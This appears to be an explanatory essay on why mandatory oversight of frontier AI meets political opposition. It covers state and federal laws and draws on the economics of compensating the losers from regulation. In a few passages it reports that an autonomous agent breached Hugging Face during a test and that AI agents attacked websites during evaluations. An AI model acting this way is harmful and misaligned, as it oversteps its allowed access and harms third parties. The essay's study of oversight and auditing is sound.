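# Why mandatory oversight of frontier AI meets opposition: the political economy of firms and states

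## What mandatory oversight requires and where it stands

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mandatory oversight means laws that require these companies to get a permit before training, hand over a model for testing, open their records to an auditor, report accidents, or stop when an official orders it. In the United States, home to most of the companies, three states have passed such laws, but Congress has not. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for such gaps, all of which depend on who would lose what under the specific rules.

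### Which models the rules cover

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous models, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A duty that applies before or during training needs a test that works that early. Most drafters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, is typical. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, the bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months.

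Training compute has some practical advantages as a marker of which models to regulate. A developer has to plan and buy it, so the amount is roughly known in advance. With similar methods, more compute tends to produce a more capable model. A compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size, and such runs need large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and as methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capability. A fixed threshold then misses models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

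Partly for that reason, the laws also set financial thresholds. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have applied a revenue test of $50 million even to the basic category of frontier developer. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower House bill, uses two financial tests instead of an operation count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

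### What each instrument demands

Compute licensing comes earliest in a model's life. A developer would need government permission for a large training run, or for the data centres and chips behind it, and an agency could refuse or attach conditions. No American law in force contains such a rule. People also use "licensing" for proposals that would license the company or the release instead of the computing. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, for example, would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, with reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the Act is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill, and that it does not define "AI company".

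In government testing, public evaluators get access to a model before its release and try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. The developer loses some weeks and has to show outsiders a product that its competitors have not seen. The timing of the requirement matters because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, and a test required only at public release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during that period.

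An outside audit assigns the checking to a private body. In Illinois, the auditor examines whether a company has complied with its own published safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). This is useful because it lets an outsider check whether the company keeps its promises, but a company could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

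Incident reporting costs developers little money, but it makes them disclose their failures, and how much they must disclose depends on the definition of an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require covered incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On a plain reading, the breach that prompted the bill would not have been reportable under it. As Broadband Breakfast observed, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only events outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

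The power to block a release, or to halt a model already in use, is the only instrument that takes a decision away from the company outright. It can be a standing requirement that developers get approval before every release, or an emergency order. Standing approval delays every model, including harmless ones, whereas an emergency order doesn't affect a developer until an official issues it, though it may then be very expensive.

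In the usual design, the burdens fall as follows.

| Instrument | Who must act | Who pays | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute licensing | Developer or data-centre owner applies; agency decides | Applicant, often through fees | Control over the size and timing of training; secrecy of plans |
| Government testing before release | Developer gives access; public evaluators test | Taxpayers for evaluators; developer for staff and computing | Time; secrets about an unreleased model |
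| Outside audit | Developer hires an auditor and opens its records | Developer | Money, staff time, internal documents |
| Incident reporting | Developer reports; agency collects | Mostly developer, at low cost | Secrecy about failures |
| Power to block release | Agency orders; developer complies | Developer, in lost sales | Control; revenue while the order lasts |

### The law in force

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists what the three laws have in common: transparency reports on models, published safety frameworks,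 incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. In a safety framework, the developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

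Illinois is the first state to require independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins note that the audit requirement does not apply until January 1, 2028, so no developer has to undergo one yet. New York's legislature had earlier passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The version passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended act instead shares California's template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an emerging common model for the states.

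None of the three statutes requires a state's approval before a model is released or sends state evaluators to test it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Even so, California's and New York's laws leave the public relying largely on what companies choose to put in their own frameworks.

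The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so developers can release them before it has reviewed them.

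In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The review covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves out other risks such as help with biological weapons. Even so, Ropes & Gray (2026) call it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. A separate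 White House accord, also voluntary, commits the leading companies to hire external auditors by the end of December.

### Three federal proposals

Three broad proposals in Congress, at various stages of drafting, would replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

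Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the bills, with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government. Duties would increase with a company's spending on AI development. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for defiance (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan's November revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human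 involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

On December 3, Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a standing requirement for government approval before any advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, the bill might change day-to-day practice less than the term suggests. The legal change would still be large, because a company that refuses review under the June order breaks no law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

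The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. Testing only before release would miss risks from models already in use inside the company. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no binding ones. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing a frontier model. Compute is one such input, so of the three, this draft comes closest to compute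 licensing.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three and think its main weakness is how slowly it would take effect. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy describes it rather modestly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, she said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

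### Wide support and no federal statute

The United States has no federal law mandating oversight of frontier AI, despite public concern and calls for government action from within the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that November said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites the statement as the reason for another bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on November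 30 and proposed legislation that would include independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models.

Some of this support is weaker than it looks. Voters can think AI is moving too fast without having chosen between licensing and audits, and AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice. Not all officials agree that there is a problem to solve. When several chief executives called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not rush.

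Still, members of both parties have backed binding rules, which have made almost no progress. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills to get it through the House's committees more easily. Those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety provisions, went to a different committee, and Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing there in November. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 with several drafts but no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law would contain.

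## Efficient reforms and the problem of paying the losers

If the stalled federal bills would do more harm than good, their failure needs no special explanation. It is harder to explain why a rule that would do more good than harm fails anyway. Economists define this case precisely, and one of their theorems implies that it should never arise. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, and the ones that don't hold in practice may explain why such a rule fails.

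### Two senses of efficiency

A change is efficient in the stricter sense if somebody gains and nobody loses, which economists call a Pareto improvement. It is efficient in the looser sense if the gains exceed the losses, so that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement, even if the winners never pay.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a mandatory testing law would lower the expected harm from AI (harm multiplied by its probability) by $100 billion, for instance by cutting the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. That is a benefit of $1,000 for each of 100 million households. The law would cost a leading developer $30 billion and a follower $25 billion, mostly in delayed sales. The net gain is $45 billion.

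On its own, this law is efficient only in the looser sense, because two companies lose heavily. The government could add a tax of $600 per household, which would raise $60 billion, and give the money to the developers.

| Party | Law alone | Payment | Law with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | +$100 billion | −$60 billion | +$40 billion |
| Leading developer | −$30 billion | +$32 billion | +$2 billion |
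| Follower | −$25 billion | +$28 billion | +$3 billion |
| Total | +$45 billion | 0 | +$45 billion |

Everyone is now better off. The payment turns a potential improvement into an actual one without creating any wealth. Any tax between $550 and $1,000 per household could also leave everyone better off if the government divided the money suitably.

Most safety rules require companies to do things they would not choose to do at their own expense, and governments seldom compensate them. An exception is when every developer would like to test for longer but fears losing customers to a faster rival, in which case a common rule could help all of them. But a rule that delays a profitable product or opens a company's records will usually leave someone worse off.

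The looser standard has well-known weaknesses. The losers may never be compensated, and a dollar counts the same whether it belongs to a poor household or a rich company. Many people would also object to paying a company to stop endangering them. These objections are about fairness, and a reform can be efficient in either sense and still be unfair.

### The Coase theorem

The idea that bargaining can produce such payments goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. George Stigler named it the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, according to Medema (2015). In its usual form, the theorem is that if bargaining is costless and the law is clear about who holds which right, the parties will agree on the efficient arrangement whoever holds the right, and who holds it affects only who pays whom.

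In the testing law example, testing is worth $100 billion to households, and developers would accept it for anything above $55 billion. If developers have the right to release untested models, households can pay them to accept testing. If households have the right to insist on testing, developers would pay at most $55 billion to avoid it and households would want at least $100 billion, so there is no deal and testing goes ahead. The models get tested in both cases, but developers are far richer in the first.

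This works only if the parties can find each other, agree on terms and hold each other to them. It also requires what Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, describe as the absence of wealth effects, meaning that what people will pay for something does not depend on how rich they are. Otherwise, giving the right to one side would change how much each side values it.

These conditions are demanding even for private disputes. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) note continuing scepticism about whether the result applies to real environmental problems, its standard textbook example. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, settling terms and enforcing them. The economic historian Douglass North and a colleague estimated that the sector handling this work accounted for 45% of American national product in 1970.

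### The political version

Applied to politics, this reasoning surprisingly implies that society should end up with efficient policies no matter who holds power, whether a dictator, a legislature or an industry with good lobbyists. A dictator who could enlarge the economy by giving up some control should do so and take a share of the increase. Who holds power would determine each person's share of the gains but not the total.

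*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem* (Acemoglu, 2002) examines what this claim requires. The parties must understand what each policy would do, be able to transfer income to one another, and be able to reach an agreement without prohibitive difficulty. Because the transfers cannot all happen at once, promises of later transfers must also be binding.

His model shows what the last premise contributes. It has one ruler and many identical citizens. A citizen who puts effort e into the open economy produces e^(1−α) + R, where α lies between 0 and 1 and R is income from natural resources. The effort costs the citizen (1−α)e. The ruler can tax everything in the open economy. Citizens can also work in an informal economy that the ruler cannot tax, but the same effort there yields only b^α times as much, where b is below 1.

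The best outcome is e = 1 in the open economy, which leaves a total of α + R after the cost of effort. However, citizens work before the ruler sets the tax. A ruler who looks only at the current period will take everything, and citizens who expect this move to the informal economy, which reduces the total to αb + R. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, b = 0.4 and R = 0.2, the total falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

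The loss disappears if the ruler can make a binding promise to take no more than R + (1−θ)α(1−b), where θ measures the citizens' bargaining strength from 0 to 1. Citizens then keep whatever they produce beyond that, so they choose e = 1. With the same numbers, the tax is between 0.2 and 0.5 depending on θ, but the total is always 0.7. The total is also 0.7 if the ruler steps down in return for a stream of payments that the citizens cannot later cancel. Acemoglu's objection to the political theorem is that no outside body can hold the people who control the state to such promises.

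### Mistaken policies and self-serving ones

A country can have a bad policy because its leaders are wrong about the policy's effects, or because they know the effects and benefit anyway. Acemoglu distinguishes these cases formally, using X for everything about a society that affects its output and P for its policies. Under the political Coase theorem, a society picks the P that gives the highest output for its X. If parts of X are uncertain, leaders pick the P they believe is best, and two similar societies can choose differently because their leaders expect different things. Under what he calls theories of social conflict, rulers knowingly choose a worse P because they gain more from it. Their choice then also depends on political circumstances, labeled Z, that don't directly affect output.

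This suggests looking for evidence in similar societies with different politics. Acemoglu's best-known case is Korea, where North and South had about the same income per person in 1950, roughly $770 in 1990 dollars. In the latest figures he had, the South had reached $12,152 and the North $1,183. He concedes that beliefs could explain why the two chose different systems at first, since northern leaders may have sincerely expected central planning to work. But he argues that beliefs cannot explain why the North kept central planning, because by the 1980s or 1990s its failure was obvious.

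A smaller example comes closer to holding beliefs constant. English Puritans founded the Massachusetts Bay colony in 1630, and historians often praise its institutions. Around the same time, other Puritans settled Providence Island in the western Caribbean, where they adopted slavery immediately and found that raiding Spanish ships was the most profitable business. The two groups had much the same religion and background, but what they could gain from coercion was very different. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

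If opposition to a policy comes from beliefs, it should weaken as evidence against those beliefs accumulates, but opposition that comes from interest can continue despite the evidence. There is much less evidence about frontier AI than there was about North Korea's economy by 1990, so a developer's opposition to a testing law could come from either beliefs or interest.

### Knight, North and where rules come from

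If efficient bargains often fail, something other than efficiency must explain the rules that societies have. The political scientist Jack Knight argued in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) that institutions come out of contests over who gets what, between parties of unequal power. In a passage quoted in *Rational choice institutionalism* (2016), he calls them "the by-product of substantive conflicts over the distributions inherent in social outcomes". Knight accepts that rules can benefit everyone, but argues that a collective benefit doesn't by itself explain why a rule exists. Somebody has to want the rule enough to bring it about, and self-interested people will not propose a rule that leaves them worse off merely because it raises the total benefit.

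Suppose, for example, that two groups need a common rule. Rule A would give each group 5. Rule B would give the stronger group 6 and the weaker group 2. Without a rule, the stronger group gets 4 and the weaker group gets nothing. The stronger group can therefore hold out for B, and the weaker group will eventually accept it because 2 is better than nothing. Together they get 8 instead of the 10 they would have had under A, though neither group intended the loss.

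As in the Coase theorem, a side payment could solve this problem. The weaker group could offer to accept A and hand over 2, leaving the stronger group with 7 and itself with 3. Both would prefer that to B. So Knight's argument is strongest where such payments are difficult.

North, who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, at first held nearly the opposite view. *Introduction to the Douglass C. North Memorial Issue* (Hodgson, 2016) traces how his thinking changed. In 1971, North and Lance Davis proposed that people create new institutions when they expect the gains to exceed the costs. Two years later, North and Robert Thomas used similar reasoning to explain the economic rise of western Europe. Their classic example was the Black Death, which made labour scarce and so expensive. Western Europe moved to wage labour while eastern Europe returned to serfdom, and North and Thomas treated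 both as rational responses to the same change in prices (VoxEU).

That example fits the efficiency view rather poorly. If the same price change can lead to either freedom or serfdom, it cannot by itself explain which of them a region got, and the serfs presumably did not see serfdom as a benefit. The economist Philip Mirowski made a related objection when he asked who does the calculating if society adopts whichever arrangement costs less. *The New Institutionalism* describes early work in this field as functionalist, meaning that it explains an institution by the need it serves. It is easy to reason the same way about AI and assume that oversight will arrive because the risks are large, without asking who would bring it about.

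In his 1981 book, North wrote that competition would eliminate inefficient institutions, but he immediately added that inefficient political structures can last a long time where decisions are made outside markets. By 1990 he no longer presumed that institutions are generally efficient. He argued that changing course can be too difficult and that existing rules shape the beliefs people use to judge alternatives.

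In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) sounds much closer to Knight. He said that formal rules serve those with the bargaining power to create them. Unequal power would not reduce efficiency if there were no transaction costs, but in practice these costs are high, especially in politics. Politicians exchange promises for votes, and it is hard to measure what a promise is worth or to enforce it. Voters have little reason to study the details, because one vote will almost never decide the outcome.

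Still, Knight thinks the struggle over shares produces the rules, while the later North gives at least as much weight to mistaken beliefs and to habits that societies inherit. New York's dropped audit requirement fits Knight's account fairly well, given the industry's influence on the talks. It would also fit if the negotiators sincerely decided that audits were not worth the trouble, and the final text alone cannot show which explanation is right.

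### What the payment would require

Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, argues that Acemoglu misread the theorem. In his view, Coase's main lesson was that transaction costs are what keep resources from going to their best use. Legislators, senior officials and well-placed lobbyists can bargain with low transaction costs, while most of the public cannot take part. Holcombe and Acemoglu largely agree about how politics works, so their dispute is mostly about what the theorem means. But Holcombe's reading has a practical advantage, because it leads us to look for the particular obstacle to an efficient outcome.

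For the $60 billion payment in the example to go through, seven conditions would have to hold.

- Shared beliefs. The two sides must roughly agree on what testing achieves. The law is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.55 percentage points. A developer who thinks the true figure is 0.2 sees a law that destroys $35 billion.
- Organised winners. Someone has to raise $600 from each of 100 million households, who would be paying for a disaster that probably would not have happened anyway. No household's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so each would prefer that the others pay.
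- Identifiable losers. The government must know who loses and how much. Both developers have a reason to exaggerate, and if they demand more than $100 billion between them, the deal is off. Some losers may be companies that do not exist yet.
- Enforceable promises. If the money arrives over ten years, a later Congress could stop paying and keep the law. A developer could equally take the money and then lobby for repeal.
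- Prompt bargaining. Suppose the benefit shrinks by $20 billion for each year of delay, because dangerous models are already in use. After three years it is $40 billion, less than the developers' costs, and there is no longer a bargain to make.
- A neutral government. The officials who arrange the deal must not have large stakes of their own. A government that relies on the developers for tax revenue or military technology may side with them or want a share for itself.
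- A single jurisdiction. If 60 million of the households live abroad, the domestic benefit is only $40 billion, and the law is worthwhile only if foreigners help to pay for it.

A single failure can prevent the payment. A majority can still pass the rule, because it can impose a cost without compensating anyone. Laws in California, New York and Illinois show that legislatures can pass at least modest mandatory rules. But without the payment, the losers still have a reason to fight, and whether they succeed depends on their power.

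Paying the losers in full in advance would avoid the problem of broken promises, but the winners often can't afford it. Busch and Muthoo illustrate this with land reform in poor villages. Large farms tend to be less productive than small ones, so dividing them up would raise total output. But a landlord who gives up land also loses bargaining power over wages and credit. The villagers cannot commit to not using the bargaining power they gain, and they have neither the cash nor the credit to buy him out at the start.

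A national government can borrow $60 billion, so a shortage of cash matters less for AI oversight than it does in a village. Putting a price on the bargaining power that a developer gives up would be harder. Once a regulator has access to the developer's models and records, the developer is in a weaker position in every later dispute, and the initial payment would have to compensate for that too.

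### A laboratory test

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, varied whether promises were enforceable while keeping other conditions fixed, which historical cases rarely allow. In 2012 they recruited 160 students at a university in Argentina to play a simplified, two-person version of Acemoglu's game for money. One player was in effect a ruler and the other a citizen, but the instructions used neutral labels and did not mention politics.

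The citizen chose an effort level e between 0 and 1, which produced a taxable income of 0.5 + 2e and leisure worth (1 − e²)/2. The two players' combined payoff was therefore 1 point with no effort and 2.5 points with full effort. At the start of each round, the citizen offered the ruler a payment for giving up the power to tax. The ruler then either gave up that power or kept it and announced a tax. After the citizen chose how hard to work, the computer determined whether the ruler's announcement was binding. If it was not, the ruler could set any tax up to the citizen's whole income.

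The researchers randomly assigned students to a role and to one of four versions of the game, which differed only in whose promises were binding and how often. Students played two practice rounds and four paid ones, and never met the same partner twice in a row. The predictions below assume that players are selfish and reason perfectly.

| Whose promises bind | Predicted combined payoff | Actual combined payoff | Rulers who gave up power |
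|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| Ruler's, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| Ruler's, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| Citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

Binding promises clearly raised the combined payoff. Compared with the version in which no promise was binding, it rose by 0.44 points when the ruler's promise had a 75% chance of being enforced, and by 0.50 when the citizen's promise was always enforced. A 25% chance of enforcement made almost no difference, although in theory it should have produced most of the possible improvement. If that carries over to politics, making a promise slightly more credible may help very little.

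Players also cooperated more than predicted when promises could not be enforced. Citizens did some work even though the ruler could take all the proceeds, and rulers who gave up power received an average of 0.59 points from citizens who were free to pay nothing. Galiani and colleagues suggest that altruism and reciprocity are likely reasons. But goodwill did not make up for the lack of enforcement. Rulers who kept power announced an average tax of 0.89 points, then demanded 1.77 when they were free to choose again, more than the average citizen had earned.

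The last row of the table is the most interesting for the problem of paying losers, because there the ruler could sell power for a guaranteed payment, yet only half did. Pairs that made the deal reached 2.49 points, almost the maximum, and the others got 1.51. Rulers who sold were offered an average of 1.19 points, while those who refused were offered an average of 0.74 and earned 1.02 by keeping power. Many of the refusals were therefore sensible, because the citizens offered too little, even though their promise to pay was credible.

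The experiment is good evidence that enforceability matters, because the researchers assigned it at random and kept the rest of the game the same, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a legislature. The students earned about $22 on average. They knew the exact payoffs, nobody had to organise a group, and a computer enforced the promises. In Congress, people disagree about the payoffs, and the body that makes a promise can usually repeal it.

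A legislature also has many members, so a bargain between some of them can hurt others who had no part in it. *Politics with(out) Coase* (2012) concludes that such harm is almost unavoidable when legislators bargain over several issues at once, and that voting on one issue at a time can reduce it. But separate votes make it harder to compensate a loser on one issue with a concession on another. Obernolte and Trahan may have created this problem when they split up their June draft, because it left the safety provisions with fewer accompanying concessions for the developers who would bear the costs.

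## Opposition that comes from beliefs about risk and regulation

Compensating the developers in the earlier example makes sense only if the testing law raises the total, and many opponents think it would not. Their reasons differ, so evidence that would change one opponent's mind may be irrelevant to another.

In that example, testing cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Suppose this is because the disaster has a 5% chance of happening and testing would prevent one in five. Besides the developers' $55 billion in costs, the law may have side effects on everyone else, such as later medicines or weaker competition. It is efficient if

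chance of disaster × share that testing prevents × $10 trillion > $55 billion + side effects.

| Person | Chance of disaster | Share prevented | Side effects | Net value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 5% | 20% | none | +$45 billion |
| Doubts the risk | 1% | 20% | none | −$35 billion |
| Doubts the instrument | 5% | 4% | none | −$35 billion |
| Fears the side effects | 5% | 20% | $80 billion | −$35 billion |

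A frightening accident might win over the opponent who doubts the risk, but it is less likely to win over the other two, who already accept the supporter's estimate of the risk. Moderate doubts about both the risk and the oversight can also combine to produce opposition. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 3% and the share that oversight would prevent at 12% expects a benefit of only $36 billion, which is less than the developers' costs.

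### How large the risk is

David Sacks is probably the best-known doubter. He is a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until spring 2026 and still co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology. In June he compared AI to climate change, as a supposed catastrophe with "very little evidence" behind it (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He said he was open to evidence, and he accepts that some models are dangerous, describing Anthropic's Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon. In September he said that the fears were turning into a panic and that politicians had a reason to amplify it in an election season (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

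WLRN reported that Trump posted his "hoax" remark on September 14, two days after the chief executives called for a slower pace. He asked why an industry would seek its own ruin, but a rule that slows every company equally need not bankrupt any of them. It is somewhat fair to question the executives' motives, since people who ask for a rule presumably expect to survive it and may expect to gain from it, but their motives don't affect how large the risk is.

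Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give a more careful version of the doubt in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that regulation should focus on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a determined person could do anyway. They recall fears in 2010 that synthetic biology would soon let amateurs build new pathogens at home. The amateurs turned out to be mostly beginners, and the disasters did not come. A similar alarm about AI followed in 2023, after students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and named companies unlikely to screen DNA orders, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

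That is the right quantity to ask about, but their comparison used the chatbots of 2023. This year AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking abilities, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which is something no encyclopedia could have done. The attacks are less relevant to biological weapons, where laboratory skill may still be the main obstacle. The synthetic biology example is also weaker than it looks, because a disaster with a 5% chance of happening fails to happen 19 times out of 20.

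### Whether the instrument would work

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and Guha and colleagues apply the word to regulation. A rule can be a poor match for the harm that motivates it, which they call regulatory mismatch. For example, if the real obstacle to making a bioweapon is access to laboratories and raw materials, controlling those may work better than controlling language models. A rule can also serve one goal at the expense of another, which they call value conflict. A licensing requirement might make models safer but leave fewer companies able to build them.

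The researchers then ask whether anyone could carry out the proposals. Licensing needs an agency, criteria for who qualifies, and standards for testing models before they reach the market. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of their article, estimates that these would take months, if not years, to establish. The researchers want Congress and agencies to work out what a rule is for and whether companies can comply with it before adopting it. They do not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Their analysis leaves out political feasibility, and they concede that an imperfect scheme may be the best that legislators can pass.

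In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, thinks release tests are unlikely to work because the risks are too broad, the uses too varied and the technology too fast-moving. Bank supervisors have leverage because a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models. He adds that outsiders cannot tell whether rented computers are training a 70-billion-parameter model or running a weather forecast. That is a fair point about small models, but a weaker one about frontier training runs because of the data centres they need. Koonin opposes prior approval but supports some mandatory oversight. He would require American developers to document their models' capabilities, test results and accidents and to show the records to a government body.

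Supporters of mandatory oversight admit that much of what it requires is missing. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's own policy proposal, finds that the measurement methods and the bodies to apply them mostly don't exist yet. One reply is that people are building them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from short audits of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare its model for them. The pilot shows that outsiders can test a model without revealing the test, though not that their tests will catch the dangers that matter. A legal duty might also speed this work up, because few people will start auditing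 firms before developers are required to hire them.

Making auditors independent is harder. In September, Sacks accused METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, of being intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat behind California's two new laws on AI auditors, worries that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Government testers would avoid that conflict, but they are hard to recruit because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026)). Hatheway wants stronger oversight than the White House was planning, but she still fears a review that the companies would help design.

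Sacks's alternative is product liability. If a model enables a damaging cyberattack, the victims can sue, so developers already have a reason to be careful. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) develops this into a general case for relying on old law. Dickinson argues that courts can apply the rules on negligence, fraud and contract to new technology as cases arise, while a legislature has to guess where the technology is going, and agencies then find their rules too cumbersome to update.

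Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. But suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of damage. It can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which are also the main reason people propose licensing and testing.

Sacks also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need no permission to slow down, because they lead the field. Either could slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to the other. He suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence, and he denies that antitrust law would prevent this. But agreements between competitors to hold back a product are a standard concern of antitrust law, so the companies would at least want some assurance from the government first.

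### What else the rules might do

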